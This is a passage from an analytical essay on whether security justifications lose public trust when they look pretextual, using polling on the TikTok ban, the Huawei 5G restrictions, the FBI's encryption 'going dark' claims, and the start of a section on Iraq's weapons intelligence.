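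In January 2026, ByteDance moved TikTok's US operations into a joint venture under investors led by Oracle, one of the would-be buyers from 2020. Oracle, whose co-founder Larry Ellison is a close ally of Trump, also took charge of security. Jang and MehChu argue that the sale showed that the original security reasons were pretextual, because it made Americans' data available to their own government's immigration agents. That would be a serious harm, but it doesn't explain why Congress voted as it did in 2024. Oracle's role is more relevant to why Trump favored this deal.

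### How opinion moved

Pew Research Center's *Internet Topline* (2025) gives the results of four surveys that used the same question, "Would you support or oppose the U.S. government banning TikTok?" The table also shows support for a ban by party and by use of the app.

| Survey | Support | Oppose | Not sure | Republicans | Democrats | TikTok users | Non-users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
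| March 2023 | 50% | 22% | 28% | 60% | 43% | 19% | 60% |
| September–October 2023 | 38% | 27% | 35% | 50% | 29% | 16% | 47% |
| July–August 2024 | 32% | 28% | 39% | 42% | 24% | 10% | 42% |
| February–March 2025 | 34% | 32% | 33% | 39% | 30% | 12% | 45% |

(Each party includes independents who lean toward it.)

Belief in the danger also fell, though by less. *Fewer Americans now support TikTok ban* (McClain, 2025) reported that 21% of adults considered TikTok a major threat to national security in early 2025, down from 29% in May 2023. Another 28% considered it a minor threat, so about half the public still saw some danger when only a third wanted a ban. Many people must have accepted at least part of the security claim but opposed a ban or been unsure about it.

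In the 2025 survey, Pew Research Center also asked opponents of a ban how much each of four possible reasons mattered to them. Sixty-one percent said "There isn't enough evidence that TikTok is a threat to the U.S." was a major reason. Opponents made up 32% of the sample, so this group is about 20% of all adults. More opponents, 74%, said the threat to free speech was a major reason.

The survey can't show how many people saw the security claims as a pretext. None of the four reasons mentioned protecting American companies or silencing critics, and people can doubt the evidence without suspecting the motive. The pollsters had not asked about reasons before, so the results also can't show whether doubts about the evidence grew as support fell.

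Some opponents may have cited the lack of evidence because it was a convenient argument. Among opponents who used TikTok, 67% called it a major reason for opposing the ban, compared with 51% of those who did not use the app.

Supporters of the ban also had mixed motives. McClain found that 83% of them cited data security as a major reason and 75% cited Chinese ownership, but 46% cited the time people spend on the app, which has nothing to do with China.

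### Rival explanations

Support had already fallen by 12 of the 16 points by October 1, 2023. That was before Congress passed the law, Romney made his remark, or Trump opposed a ban in March 2024 and later refused to enforce one, so none of those events can have caused most of the decline. People could have suspected a pretext for earlier reasons, such as Trump's orders in 2020, but anyone who argues this would have to explain why half the public still supported a ban in March 2023.

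That first figure may have been unusually high. The survey in Pew Research Center's *By more than two-to-one, Americans support U.S. government banning TikTok* (2023) ran while TikTok's chief executive was testifying before Congress, and respondents answered 14 questions about US foreign policy and the country's image before the one about a ban. Both could have made them think more about China. SSRS's *Washington Post Poll Finds More Americans Support a TikTok Ban* reported only 41% support that spring. Some of the later fall may therefore have come from the hearing fading from the news rather than from a loss of trust.

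Differences between pollsters are as large as the whole decline in support. In May 2024, Ipsos (2024) found 50% support for a ban, while Pew Research Center found 32% that summer. Ipsos asked how strongly people supported or opposed a ban, and only 18% said they didn't know, compared with 39% who weren't sure in Pew's survey. Comparing Pew's first figure with the Ipsos figure would suggest that opinion had not changed.

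The word "ban" also leaves out the law's option of a sale. *Americans Are Divided on Support for Banning TikTok* (Cousens, 2024) reported that 42% of registered voters supported a ban and 44% opposed it. When the pollsters explained that TikTok could avoid a ban by finding a buyer with no ties to the Chinese government, support rose to 49% and opposition fell to 39%. Democrats moved most, from 38% support to 50%. Many people who disliked a ban were apparently willing to accept a forced sale, the measure officials said would remove the danger.

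Growing use of the app explains little of the fall. Pew Research Center's *8 facts about Americans and TikTok* (2026) reports that 33% of adults used TikTok in 2023 and 37% in 2025. In March 2023, support for a ban was 41 points lower among users than among non-users. If only the new users' views had changed, support would have fallen by less than 2 points. Even twice that growth in use would account for only 3 or 4 points of the 16-point fall.

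Most of the people who changed their minds did not use TikTok. Pew Research Center's *A declining share of adults, and few teens* (2023) found that support among non-users dropped by 13 points between March and the fall of 2023, while users' views did not change significantly. Support fell from 71% to 49% among people aged 65 and over and stayed at 29% among those under 30. Guisinger's *TikTok Report* connects young people's opposition to a wider preference for less conflict in foreign policy. That preference may explain why young people opposed a ban, but it can't explain why support fell among older people.

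Support for a ban also fell among people who knew that ByteDance was based in China, from 60% in March 2023 to 43% that autumn, so ignorance of the China connection doesn't explain the decline either. These people knew the central fact in the government's case, and most of them didn't use TikTok. They may have come to doubt the case, but they may instead have heard more about free speech or stopped hearing about TikTok.

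Trump's change of position fits the later figures better. Between the fall of 2023 and early 2025, support for a ban fell by 11 points among Republicans and rose by 1 point among Democrats. The share of Republicans who saw TikTok as a major threat fell from 41% in May 2023 to 25%, while among Democrats it stayed at about one in five. So nearly all the decline in the share of people who saw a major threat came from Trump's own party. Republicans may have followed Trump without questioning anyone's motives.

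The explanation that Republicans followed Trump has two problems. Pew didn't ask about the threat between May 2023 and early 2025, so Republican concern could have fallen before Trump spoke. And 65% of Republicans still supported a ban in the Ipsos poll about two months after he spoke, so if they followed him, they did so slowly.

The Pew surveys barely test whether leaving a declared threat running reduced public support for a ban. The last one ended on March 2, 2025, six weeks into Trump's first delay, when support was slightly higher than it had been the previous summer. Napolitan News Service's *Half of Voters Believe President Trump Should Enforce the TikTok Ban* (2025) is more useful. That September, after months of delay, 51% of registered voters thought that Trump should enforce the ban, compared with 44% who had favored the law in January. The September poll mentioned the Supreme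 Court's decision, so some of the support may have come from people who cared more about the courts than about TikTok. Still, it gives no sign that non-enforcement destroyed support. Only 15% of voters were following the story very closely, and many of the others may never have noticed the contradiction.

### What the experiments add

In *National security versus freedom of speech* (2025), Tran, Diep and Booth studied 498 people who did not use TikTok, the group whose support for a ban had fallen most. They presented the issue to participants as one of either national security or free speech. People who saw TikTok as a greater threat were more likely to support a ban only if they had been given the national security version. Concern about free speech reduced support with either version.

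If news coverage moves from spying to censorship, support for a ban could therefore fall even among people who still think TikTok is a threat, because they may stop basing their opinion of a ban on that threat. The researchers did not randomly assign people's views of the threat, though, so some other difference between worried and unworried participants could explain the result. They also did not test a version of the story in which officials had a commercial motive.

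*U.S. Public Opinion and Government Regulation of Foreign Social Media Apps* (2025) reports a choice experiment with 1,494 respondents in November 2024. Respondents read descriptions of foreign apps with randomly varied features and decided which apps the government should ban, which made it possible to measure how much each feature affected their decisions. Risks to the US military, intelligence agencies or companies mattered most. Respondents were less likely to want a ban when an app posed little such risk, protected users' data well or was privately owned. Different groups of respondents answered in much the same way, which the paper calls a "hidden consensus" on what to ban, and they tended to favor banning apps with features like TikTok's.

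Other polls also suggest that people distinguish between measures. Morning Consult's *Most Americans Oppose Bans on Social Media Apps* (2023) reported that most people opposed banning social media apps in general but were much more willing to restrict apps with owners they considered hostile to the United States. In early 2024, AP-NORC's *Most adults support banning TikTok on government devices* (2024) found the public evenly split on a full ban, while 56% wanted TikTok off government devices, where a leak could do obvious damage. Most people also believed the manipulation argument that the Supreme Court declined to rely on. In Reuters' *Poll*, 58% agreed that the Chinese government used TikTok to influence American opinion, and 13% disagreed.

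The choice experiment took place after nearly all of the fall in support for a TikTok ban. If general distrust of security claims had caused that fall, respondents should have cared much less about the security risks of other foreign apps. They still gave those risks more weight than anything else. But the researchers told them how risky each app was, whereas in real life people have to decide whether to believe an official who says an app is dangerous. The experiment therefore shows that people will act on a security danger they accept, but not how many would accept one on the government's word.

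People who detect a commercial motive may not always object to it. Survey respondents took into account jobs and whether American companies had similar access to the app's home market. A voter who resents China for keeping out American apps could see the TikTok law as protectionist and support it for that reason.

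## Huawei and the mixing of security with trade talks

American officials made a similar case against Huawei, the Chinese maker of phones and telecoms equipment, but they had to convince allied governments as well as their own public. A mobile operator that buys Huawei's equipment depends on the company for years of repairs and software updates, whereas a user who stops trusting an app can delete it. The United States warned that China's government could exploit this dependence to spy on other countries or disrupt their networks. While American officials were pressing this case, Trump said he might bargain over Huawei in trade talks with China, which gave the allies an unusually clear reason to doubt his motives.

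### What a supplier could do

In a mobile network, base stations exchange radio signals with phones, and a central system called the core routes calls and data. A company that controlled the core could copy records of who contacted whom and where they were. Encryption hides the content of many messages but not these records. Base stations reveal less, but a harmful update to them could cut off phones across a region. Inspectors can't rule this out by testing equipment before an operator installs it, because the supplier keeps sending new software afterwards.

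Chinese law might force Huawei to help the country's intelligence services. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organizations and citizens to support and cooperate with the state's intelligence work. The law does not specify whether this includes tampering with equipment abroad, and Huawei has said it would refuse. Outsiders have no good way to test that promise because any order would probably be secret. A company in a one-party state also can't count on the courts to protect it if it refuses.

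These arguments support the claim that Beijing could use Huawei for spying, but they do not prove that it has. The capacity alone can still justify caution. A bank can sensibly refuse to give its vault keys to a man who owes money to a gang, even if he has never stolen anything. How much the bank should pay to avoid hiring him depends on how likely the gang is to use him, which is much harder to estimate. If officials describe the capacity for spying as proven spying, listeners who find no proof may reject the sound part of the argument too.

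### The arrest of Meng Wanzhou

On December 1, 2018, Canadian police arrested Meng Wanzhou, Huawei's chief financial officer, in Vancouver at the request of the United States. Global News reported that Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, declared a 90-day truce in their trade war the same day. US authorities alleged that Meng had deceived banks into breaking American sanctions on Iran, according to Fortune's *Trump* (2018). The charges did not concern spying through phone networks, so a verdict would not show whether Huawei's equipment was safe.

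In the following days, both governments insisted that the case and the trade talks were separate. Then Trump told a Reuters interviewer who asked about Meng, "I would certainly intervene if I thought it was necessary." He gave two possible reasons, the largest trade deal ever made and national security. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump comments upend US approach to Huawei, trade talks* (2018) said he had "obliterated the distinction" and made Meng look like a possible pawn. The remark was especially awkward for Canada, which was holding her on America's behalf. Plant's *Trump’s willingness to intervene in Meng case roils Canada’s justification* reported new questions about Canada's role in a dispute between two superpowers.

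Trump mixed security with trade again in May 2019. His administration put Huawei on the "entity list", an export control that stops a company from acquiring American technology without government approval. A week later, he called Huawei "very dangerous" from a security and military standpoint but said he could imagine a trade deal including it "in some form," according to BBC's *Trump says Huawei could be part of trade deal*.

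Trump had openly shown that he was ready to trade the measure away, which is one sign of a pretext. In 2018 he had also eased a crippling export ban on ZTE, another Chinese telecoms company, after an appeal from Xi. But other evidence suggests that the security concern was sincere. A committee of the House of Representatives had warned against Huawei's equipment in 2012, long before the trade war. The trade deal that Trump signed in January 2020 left the restrictions on Huawei in place, and his administration tightened them four months later. Protectionism is also a weak explanation, since the United States had no large maker of mobile base stations to protect. Most likely, many officials believed the warning, and the president was willing to ease the restrictions in exchange for trade concessions.

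Meng's case did end in a deal, but under President Biden. In September 2021, prosecutors agreed to suspend and later drop the charges, and she accepted a statement that she had misled a bank. She flew home as China freed two Canadians it had detained days after her arrest. The White House denied that this was an exchange, but people who already saw Meng as a bargaining chip had little reason to change their minds.

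### What British inspectors published

Britain checked Huawei's equipment at the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC), which opened in November 2010 under an agreement between the company and the government. Huawei owned the centre, but the people who worked there needed the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services. The head of the National Cyber Security Centre, Britain's cyber defence agency, chaired a board that oversaw the work and published a report each year.

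The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) completed evaluations of 39 products in 2018. Its oversight board concluded in the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019* (2019) that Huawei's approach to software development brought "significantly increased risk to UK operators." Huawei had made no material progress on the problems the board had raised a year earlier, and the board had seen nothing to give it confidence in the company's plan to fix them. The board could offer only "limited assurance" that Britain could manage the risks in the long term.

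The law firm Skadden, in *UK Government Issues Report on Huawei* (2019), called this the most detailed public expression of concern about Huawei's products by any national government so far, and thought that it bolstered the American case. It did so only in part, because the cyber agency did not believe that Chinese state interference had caused the defects, DW reported, but thought that "a range of actors" could exploit them. Criminals or another country's spies could do so even if Beijing never gave Huawei an order. Fixing every defect would also leave Huawei subject to Chinese law, an issue that the board did not address, as IT World Canada pointed out.

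Huawei's rotating chairman, Guo Ping, drew a very different conclusion, saying the findings confirmed that "backdoors," or hidden ways into the equipment, did not exist (Huawei, 2019). That overstates the findings, because inspectors who think the defects they found were accidental have not shown that nothing else is hidden. They also have to establish "binary equivalence," meaning that the program running on the equipment matches the source code they reviewed. Without that match, clean source code is weak evidence about the equipment itself. The centre was still reporting on this problem in 2019.

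The British findings were more credible than an unsupported claim from the US government. A senior Huawei executive was the board's deputy chair, and the members agreed the report unanimously, even though Huawei had reason to want a milder verdict. The board also decided that the report needed no confidential annex, so the public could read the full assessment, unlike the classified evidence in the TikTok case.

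The board had also reassured people in its *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2016 Annual Report*, which advised that any risks to national security "have been sufficiently mitigated." The board withdrew that assessment after inspectors found new problems, and its *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2017 Annual Report* offered only limited assurance for 2017–18. If the board had been raising alarm for its own gain, it would have done so from the start.

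Even so, ordinary readers couldn't inspect Huawei's source code and had to trust the people who did. The centre also examined only Huawei's products. Before replacing them with equipment from Huawei's European rivals, Ericsson or Nokia, an operator needs to know whether that equipment has fewer defects, and the centre's reports don't compare them.

### How managed risk became a ban

In January 2020, the British government decided to manage the risk by keeping Huawei out of the core of the country's 5G networks and limiting it to 35% of the rest. The decision disappointed the US government. In July, Britain banned operators from buying new Huawei 5G equipment after the end of the year and told them to remove what they had by the end of 2027.

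American sanctions explain much of the change. In May 2020, the United States extended its controls to chips that foreign factories made for Huawei with American technology, an early version of the approach it later took to AI chips. Britain's cyber agency concluded that Huawei would have to redesign its products around unfamiliar components, making the products much harder for inspectors to vouch for.

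The engineering evidence had barely changed. The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2020*, which covered the previous year's work, reported limited progress by Huawei and the same limited assurance as before. The board added that this did "not suggest that UK networks are more vulnerable than last year," and that it had played no part in the 2020 decisions. Computer Weekly's *NCSC sees no ‘significant improvement’ in Huawei’s overall security practices* described the perceived risks as manageable.

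The American sanctions helped create the risk that Britain gave as its reason for banning Huawei. They would make the company's future equipment harder to check, whether the United States had imposed them out of fear of spying or to gain leverage over China. Britain could therefore accept the technical argument without changing its view of Beijing's intentions.

Political pressure may also have mattered. American officials had threatened to share less intelligence with allies that used Huawei, and members of Britain's governing party had rebelled over the January decision. Someone who already suspected the Americans could see the technical explanation as cover for giving in. The timing fits both explanations, since the sanctions were a form of pressure but also really changed the equipment.

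### Why some allies took longer

| Country | Main decisions on Huawei |
|---|---|
| Australia | Excluded it from 5G in August 2018 |
| Britain | Limited its role in January 2020 and banned new purchases that July |
| Canada | Announced a ban from 5G in May 2022 |
| Germany | Agreed with operators in July 2024 to remove Chinese parts from 5G cores by the end of 2026 |
| Spain | Was keeping it in mobile networks as of October 2026 |

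Australia acted before Meng's arrest, so Trump's offer to intervene can't have affected its decision. Australia relied on the capacity argument and warned operators about suppliers that a foreign government could direct outside the normal legal process.

Trump's remarks seem most likely to have done damage in Canada, which took longer to ban Huawei than Britain or Australia. But while China held the two Canadians, the government had a strong reason not to provoke Beijing, whatever it thought of the American warning. It announced the ban eight months after their release. Trump had also left office by then, so the timing does not show whether fear of retaliation or distrust of him caused the delay.

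Government decisions also do not show what voters believed. Even strong support for a ban among Canadians would not show how they viewed American motives, since a person who saw Meng's arrest as a trade ploy could still want Huawei out of the network.

### Europe's rules in 2026

The European Union began in 2020 with a "5G Security Toolbox" of recommended measures, which left national governments to decide what to do about risky suppliers. *The spotlight on suppliers* (Charalambous and Michael, 2026) describes the European Commission's plan to overhaul the EU's Cybersecurity Act as the natural next step.

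The Commission proposed the new rules in January 2026. They would let the EU designate a foreign country as a source of cyber risk, treat suppliers with ties to that country as high-risk and exclude them from essential infrastructure. Mobile operators would have at most 36 months to remove those suppliers' components from key parts of their networks, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Cybersecurity Act* (2026). According to Telecompaper's *EU states call for flexible deadline to remove risky suppliers from 5G*, the proposal was not yet law at the start of December, and national governments wanted a more flexible deadline based on the level of risk and the available alternatives.

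In late November, the governments also dropped the plan to name countries. *EU withdraws plan to designate countries such as China as cyber security* (Kitson, 2026) reports that they feared economic retaliation from Beijing. Regulators would instead assess individual companies and keep the power to ban or remove their equipment. Bart Groothuis, a Dutch member of the European Parliament, objected that failing to name adversaries could weaken the EU's influence. The change also makes officials less candid, because the legal worry about Huawei is a worry about China, and they would now have to express it as a judgment about a company. The governments had a commercial reason to play down a security motive, rather than to invent one as critics usually allege.

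Member states still differ widely in how they treat Huawei. El Español's *Alemania allana el camino para expulsar a Huawei mientras que España decide* (2026) described Germany and Spain as the two EU countries most exposed to Chinese suppliers, and reported that Germany was preparing to expel Huawei while Spain was choosing to keep it. *L'Allemagne envisage d'élargir les restrictions visant les équipements chinois dans ses réseaux* (Semlali, 2026) reported that in November Germany's network regulator was considering whether to class 5G base stations as especially sensitive for the first time, which could extend the German restrictions well beyond the network core. Nokia and Ericsson would be among the likely beneficiaries, so the charge of protectionism is more plausible in Europe than it was in the United States.

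Bork (2026), in *Cybersicherheit als Instrument der Handelspolitik*, presents cybersecurity as a tool of trade policy and argues that a supplier's origin reveals little about how vulnerable its equipment is. China's commerce ministry, MOFCOM, called the European Commission's idea of "non-technical risk" subjective and arbitrary. The Austrian operator Magenta Telekom told the Chinese state news agency Xinhua that certification and clear security requirements would be better than excluding manufacturers for their origin alone (*Austrian operators warn of costs, long timelines as certain EU countries move*, 2026).

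Each of these critics except Bork has an obvious stake in the outcome, but that doesn't make the objection wrong. A supplier's country of origin is a poor guide to how many defects its products have. It is more useful for judging who could order the supplier to send a harmful update, which no certificate can settle. A government worried about both dangers would need to inspect every supplier's products and consider which states have power over each supplier.

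Doubt about American motives did not prevent restrictions in Britain, Canada or Germany. It may have delayed them, but cost and fear of Chinese retaliation could have caused the delay on their own, and both were still slowing European action in 2026. The delay has made action more expensive because operators kept installing equipment they may now have to remove. Magenta cited an industry estimate that replacing it could cost European operators up to €40 billion.

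## Police warnings about encryption

While American officials were warning allies that China could spy through Huawei's equipment, the FBI was trying to preserve its own access to Americans' phones and messages. It said encryption, which scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it, was keeping evidence from investigators even when a judge had approved a search. Its critics mostly accepted that this happened, but they suspected the FBI of exaggerating how often, to win a power it had wanted since the early 1990s.

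### What encryption keeps from investigators

With end-to-end encryption, only the sender's and recipient's devices hold the keys to a message. The messaging company carries the encrypted text but can't read it, so it can't give police readable messages even when they have a warrant, though it may have records of contacts to hand over.

Phones also encrypt the data stored on them, and the owner's passcode unlocks it. Police can therefore have a suspect's phone and a warrant to search it without being able to see what is on it. The FBI calls both kinds of lost access "going dark."

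### The Clipper chip

In April 1993, the White House proposed the Clipper chip, a microchip for telephones that would encrypt calls strongly but let the government decode them. Two federal agencies would each keep half of every chip's key (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, *Doomed to Repeat History*, 2015). Police with legal authority to tap a call would obtain both halves.

Nobody had to use the chip, but only 2 of the 320 public comments on it were positive. Some people objected to trusting the government with the keys. Others suspected that the chip was the first step toward outlawing all other encryption. That suspicion had some basis, since the FBI argued for prohibiting encryption that did not meet the government's standard, according to *A Milestone in Encryption Control*.

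Critics also suspected that the National Security Agency (NSA), which designed the chip's encryption method, was keeping the method secret to hide weaknesses. A panel of outside experts examined it and found no significant risk that anyone could break it by a shortcut. The serious flaw was in the part of the chip that guaranteed police access.

Blaze (2011) recalls in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* how he found the flaw while working at AT&T's Bell Laboratories. Before each call, a chip sent a packet containing the call's key in a form that only the government could unlock. The receiving chip would not decode the call until it had a valid packet, but its only test of validity was a 16-bit checksum, a short number calculated partly from the packet's contents. There are only 65,536 possible 16-bit numbers, so a caller could have a computer try random packets until one passed, typically after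 tens of thousands of attempts. The call would then be strongly encrypted, and the police could not use the packet to decrypt it.

The NSA had given Blaze the device he tested and agreed in advance that he could publish his results, which it would have been unlikely to do if it were plotting to hide the system's weaknesses. The government gave up on this kind of scheme in 2000, but the proposal left many computer scientists wary of the next request.

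The FBI also made a testable forecast in 1992, warning that within three years at most 40% of wiretaps would be intelligible, and perhaps none, according to *Keys Under Doormats* (Abelson, Anderson et al., 2015). That didn't happen. But unlike a tornado warning, which can't stop a tornado, the FBI's warning may have helped prevent what it predicted, because Congress responded to the FBI's concerns in 1994 with a law that preserved wiretapping on the new digital phone networks.

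### The argument over special access

Abelson and 14 co-authors, including Blaze, were responding to new demands from Comey, then the FBI's director, and David Cameron, then Britain's prime minister. They made three technical objections to building police access into encrypted systems.

Many services now create a temporary key and delete it right after use, so a thief who steals a company's key today can't read last year's messages. Guaranteeing police access would mean reversing this practice. It would also add complicated software to a huge range of products, and this software would be harder to test because police would use it secretly. Whoever stored the keys would become an attractive target. Chinese agents had already broken into a Google database of surveillance targets.

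A company that built an access system for the FBI would also find it hard to refuse other governments. If a British company's messaging app had users in China, the Chinese government could demand the same access that the British government had.

Abelson and colleagues asked officials for a concrete design that engineers could examine. They did not object to lawful surveillance itself. Comey had said that the FBI wanted to use "the front door," with court orders and clear legal rules. His description covered who would be allowed in, but not how to build a door that thieves couldn't use.

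Police answer that refusing access also has victims. In 2015, someone shot and killed Brittney Mills, who was eight months pregnant, at the door of her home in Baton Rouge, Louisiana. Her family said she kept a diary on her iPhone, but investigators couldn't open it. The diary may or may not have identified the killer. The harm encryption does is generally hard to measure for this reason, since police can count the phones they fail to open but not the crimes they would have solved by opening them. Cases like this support the claim that going dark is a real problem, but they don't make safe access easier to build.

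### The San Bernardino iPhone

In December 2015, two attackers killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. The FBI seized an iPhone that one of them, Syed Rizwan Farook, had used. The phone could erase its data after ten wrong passcodes and imposed delays between guesses. Without these protections, a computer could have tried every likely passcode.

The FBI said it needed Apple's help to get in. Apple refused, saying that helping could compromise the security of its other users. The table draws on *A Special Inquiry Regarding the Accuracy of FBI Statements* (2018), the Justice Department inspector general's account of what was happening inside the bureau.

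| Date in 2016 | Event |
|---|---|
| February 9 | Comey tells Congress that the FBI can't get into the phone |
| February 11 | A manager asks other units for any solution, and one unit's chief starts contacting outside companies |
| February 16 | Prosecutors obtain a court order requiring Apple to help |
| March 1 | Comey tells Congress that the FBI needs Apple's assistance |
| March 16 | An outside company comes forward with a possible method |
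| March 28 | Prosecutors tell the court that the FBI has accessed the phone |

The inspector general found that Comey's testimony was accurate when he gave it, because the FBI could not yet get into the phone. But the bureau had not searched properly for a way in before going to court. The chief who contacted outside companies ran a unit that broke into devices for national security investigations. He knew that one company was almost 90% of the way to a solution, but nobody had asked him to check with that company. The cryptographic unit, which handled phones in criminal cases, had asked its partners only about solutions they already had.

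The cryptographic unit's chief also had a reason not to look too hard for a way into the phone. He admitted he was frustrated when an outside company's method ended the case against Apple, and he asked the colleague who had brought in that company why he had done so. Amy Hess, a senior FBI official, called Farook's phone the "poster child" for going dark. She had feared that the chief was concealing a solution to win a ruling against Apple, but the inspector general found no evidence that he was.

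Some of the failure had a more innocent explanation. The national security unit's chief said he had long understood that his classified tools were off limits in criminal cases, so he didn't think the phone was his responsibility. The FBI also disputed that better coordination would have saved any time. It said the company had developed the method on its own, although the unit chief said he had asked the company to prioritize the work.

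The FBI's leaders therefore seem to have believed that only Apple could help, but they relied on a unit whose chief wanted the case to continue. An organization's leaders can sincerely make a claim that reflects a subordinate's motive.

The phone turned out to contain only information about Farook's work and nothing about the plot, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Race to unlock San Bernardino shooter's iPhone was delayed* (2018). Its contents did little to support the FBI's case, though investigators could not have known this without opening it. The outside method worked on one model and operating system, and later phones might resist it, so its success did not show that police could do without help from manufacturers.

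### The miscounted phones

By early 2018, Christopher Wray, Comey's successor, was telling audiences that the FBI had failed to open nearly 7,800 phones in a single year despite having legal authority to search them. According to Criminal Legal News, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, noted that the FBI had reported only 880 such devices for 2016, which made the new number look odd.

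In April 2018, ten members of the House Judiciary Committee, from both parties, told Wray that his figure was "highly questionable." EFF reported that they cited the growing market for unlocking tools and the inspector general's findings about San Bernardino. One unlocking tool, GrayKey, could allegedly crack even the iPhone X, then Apple's newest model. The members' doubt about the FBI's claim about one phone had extended to its claim about thousands. This was reasonable because both claims came from the same agency and supported the same request.

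The doubt was also correct. On May 22, The Washington Post reported that the true number of phones was probably between 1,000 and 2,000, and the FBI acknowledged a significant overcount. Staff had combined three databases and counted some phones more than once, according to WLRN's *FBI Over-Counted Encrypted Phones Connected To Crimes* (2018). The bureau had used this method since April 2016, and its tests had missed the flaw. *Why Jimmy Can’t Count* (Pfefferkorn, 2018), citing Forbes, adds that a contractor had also counted encrypted apps and files as devices.

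Wray had said that the locked phones were more than half of those the FBI collected that year, which would put the total between about 7,800 and 15,500. With Pfefferkorn's figure of around 1,200 locked phones, the share would fall to between 8% and 15%, unless the same error had also inflated the total. Investigators would still be unable to search a lot of phones, but the lower figure is a much weaker argument for redesigning everyone's phones.

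The FBI had discovered the mistake in April, about a month before the Post's story. Attorney General Jeff Sessions still used the old figure in a speech on May 7, and a Justice Department official repeated it to a reporter the next day. Human Rights Watch (2018) and 20 other groups asked the inspector general to find out why. Sessions may not have known about the error, but the FBI had a duty to tell him, and an uncorrected mistake looks much like a lie to outsiders.

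Pfefferkorn, a critic of the FBI's position, was willing to assume that the bureau had not invented the number. She suggested that its wish for new powers might have made people less careful, perhaps unconsciously. An agency might produce ten estimates, of which five are too high and five too low by chance. If its staff recheck only the low ones because those look wrong to them, the published estimates will be too high on average even though nobody has lied. The FBI also had money at stake. In its 2018 budget request, it relied on the inflated count when asking for $21.6 million for work on "going dark".

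In a statement quoted by National Review, the bureau insisted that "Going Dark remains a serious problem." The corrected estimate supports a milder version of this claim, since even 1,000 locked phones could include some with important evidence. But neither the old figure nor the new one measures how many investigations failed for lack of access.

### Encryption policy since 2024

In 2024, American officials discovered that Chinese hackers had broken into major US phone companies in a campaign known as Salt Typhoon. The hackers copied calling records, some private communications and information about court-ordered surveillance. That December, the government's cybersecurity agency advised senior officials and politicians to use only end-to-end encrypted messaging.

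The intrusions supported the warning in *Keys Under Doormats* that systems built for lawful surveillance attract spies. They also made the US government look inconsistent, because it was recommending technology that the FBI had complained about for years. The FBI's own position had changed less than that suggests, since it recommended "responsibly managed encryption," its term for encryption that still lets a company give investigators readable data when they have a warrant.

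In early 2025, press reports revealed that the British government had gone beyond requests and secretly ordered Apple to provide access to encrypted backups that users around the world kept on the company's servers. Apple responded by withdrawing its strongest backup encryption from British customers. In August, the US director of national intelligence said that Britain had agreed to drop the demand, but by October the press was reporting a new order limited to British users. The British government would not confirm that either order existed, so the public had no official justification to evaluate.

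In the European Union, the stated danger is child sexual abuse. In 2022, the European Commission proposed rules that could have required companies to scan even encrypted messages for abusive material. Critics call the proposal "Chat Control." Negotiators have since provisionally excluded end-to-end encrypted content, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026). In late November, they still disagreed about how far companies could go in voluntarily scanning other messages, including whether a judge should have to approve it. Talks in September had ended without agreement on private chats, Rudl (2026) reported in *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins*. The next round was due on December 8.

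Companies may keep scanning unencrypted messages under temporary rules that run until April 2028. The European Parliament had insisted that these rules also exclude encrypted chats, according to Euronews' *EU Parliament excludes end-to-end chats from message-scanning regime* (2026).

### Who lost confidence in the FBI

A slim majority of the public initially sided with the FBI against Apple. Pew Research Center's *More Support for Justice Department Than for Apple* (2016) surveyed 1,002 adults that February, within days of the court order. It found that 51% thought Apple should unlock Farook's phone, 38% thought it should not and 11% had no opinion. Republicans and Democrats gave almost identical answers, and people who had heard a lot about the dispute answered much like those who had heard less.

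Elmer-DeWitt (2016) reported that internet polls that week strongly favored Apple but varied in rigor. Pew's question also simplified the issue, because the court had not asked Apple to unlock the phone itself, only to help the FBI get around the auto-erase function (NPR, 2016).

*Keys Under Doormats* opposed the FBI's position much more strongly than the public did, but it considered a rule for everybody's devices, while Pew asked about one phone, which a dead terrorist had used. When the government proposed the Clipper chip, a system for ordinary callers, 80% of Americans opposed it in a March 1994 CNN/TIME poll, Kehl and colleagues report. The gap between the experts and the public in 2016 may therefore have come partly from the different questions they were considering, and not only from their different knowledge.

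Neither poll can measure how the inflated figures affected public trust, because both came before the FBI admitted its mistake. The visible damage was among lawmakers and specialists. Pfefferkorn wrote that the FBI's credibility on going dark was "in tatters," but she already opposed what it wanted. Criticism from former Justice Department officials is stronger evidence. In *The FBI's Mistake on Encryption*, Kris (2018) called the overcount "a pretty bad mistake." He had once led the department's national security division, though he disclosed that his firm now advised technology companies. Jennifer Daskal, another former national security official at the department, told NPR that the error undercut trust in the bureau and weakened its case for urgency.

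Both doubted the FBI's account of how common the problem was, which was wrong, but neither concluded that locked phones were harmless. The bureau could have limited the damage by publishing a reliable count. Techdirt's *Since The FBI Can't Be Bothered To Do It* (2020) reported that it had not done so by March 2020, and Techdirt was still complaining about the uncorrected figure in August 2022. Even a lawmaker who sympathized with the police had only a newspaper's estimate to cite.

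## Iraq's missing weapons and later intelligence warnings

The FBI's inflated count of locked phones weakened its case on one policy. American and British officials made a far more harmful mistake when they gave Iraq's supposed weapons of mass destruction as the main reason for invading in March 2003. Both governments later issued warnings about Syria and Ukraine based on much better evidence, so these cases can help show whether doubt about one security claim spreads to later, sounder ones.

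### Error, overstatement or pretext

On September 24, 2002, the British prime minister, Tony Blair, told the House of Commons that the threat from Iraq's weapons would at some point become a reality, according to The Independent's *Chilcot report*. His government published an intelligence dossier the same day. In February 2003, Colin Powell, the US secretary of state, played intercepted Iraqi conversations to the United Nations Security Council. After the invasion, inspectors found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons and no active nuclear program.

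The false claim that Iraq had banned weapons was partly an honest error. Intelligence agencies in several countries believed that Iraq had kept weapons it once possessed. A US presidential commission concluded in 2005 that the American agencies had been wrong in almost all of their judgments about Iraq's weapons, but it found no evidence that political pressure had changed those judgments.

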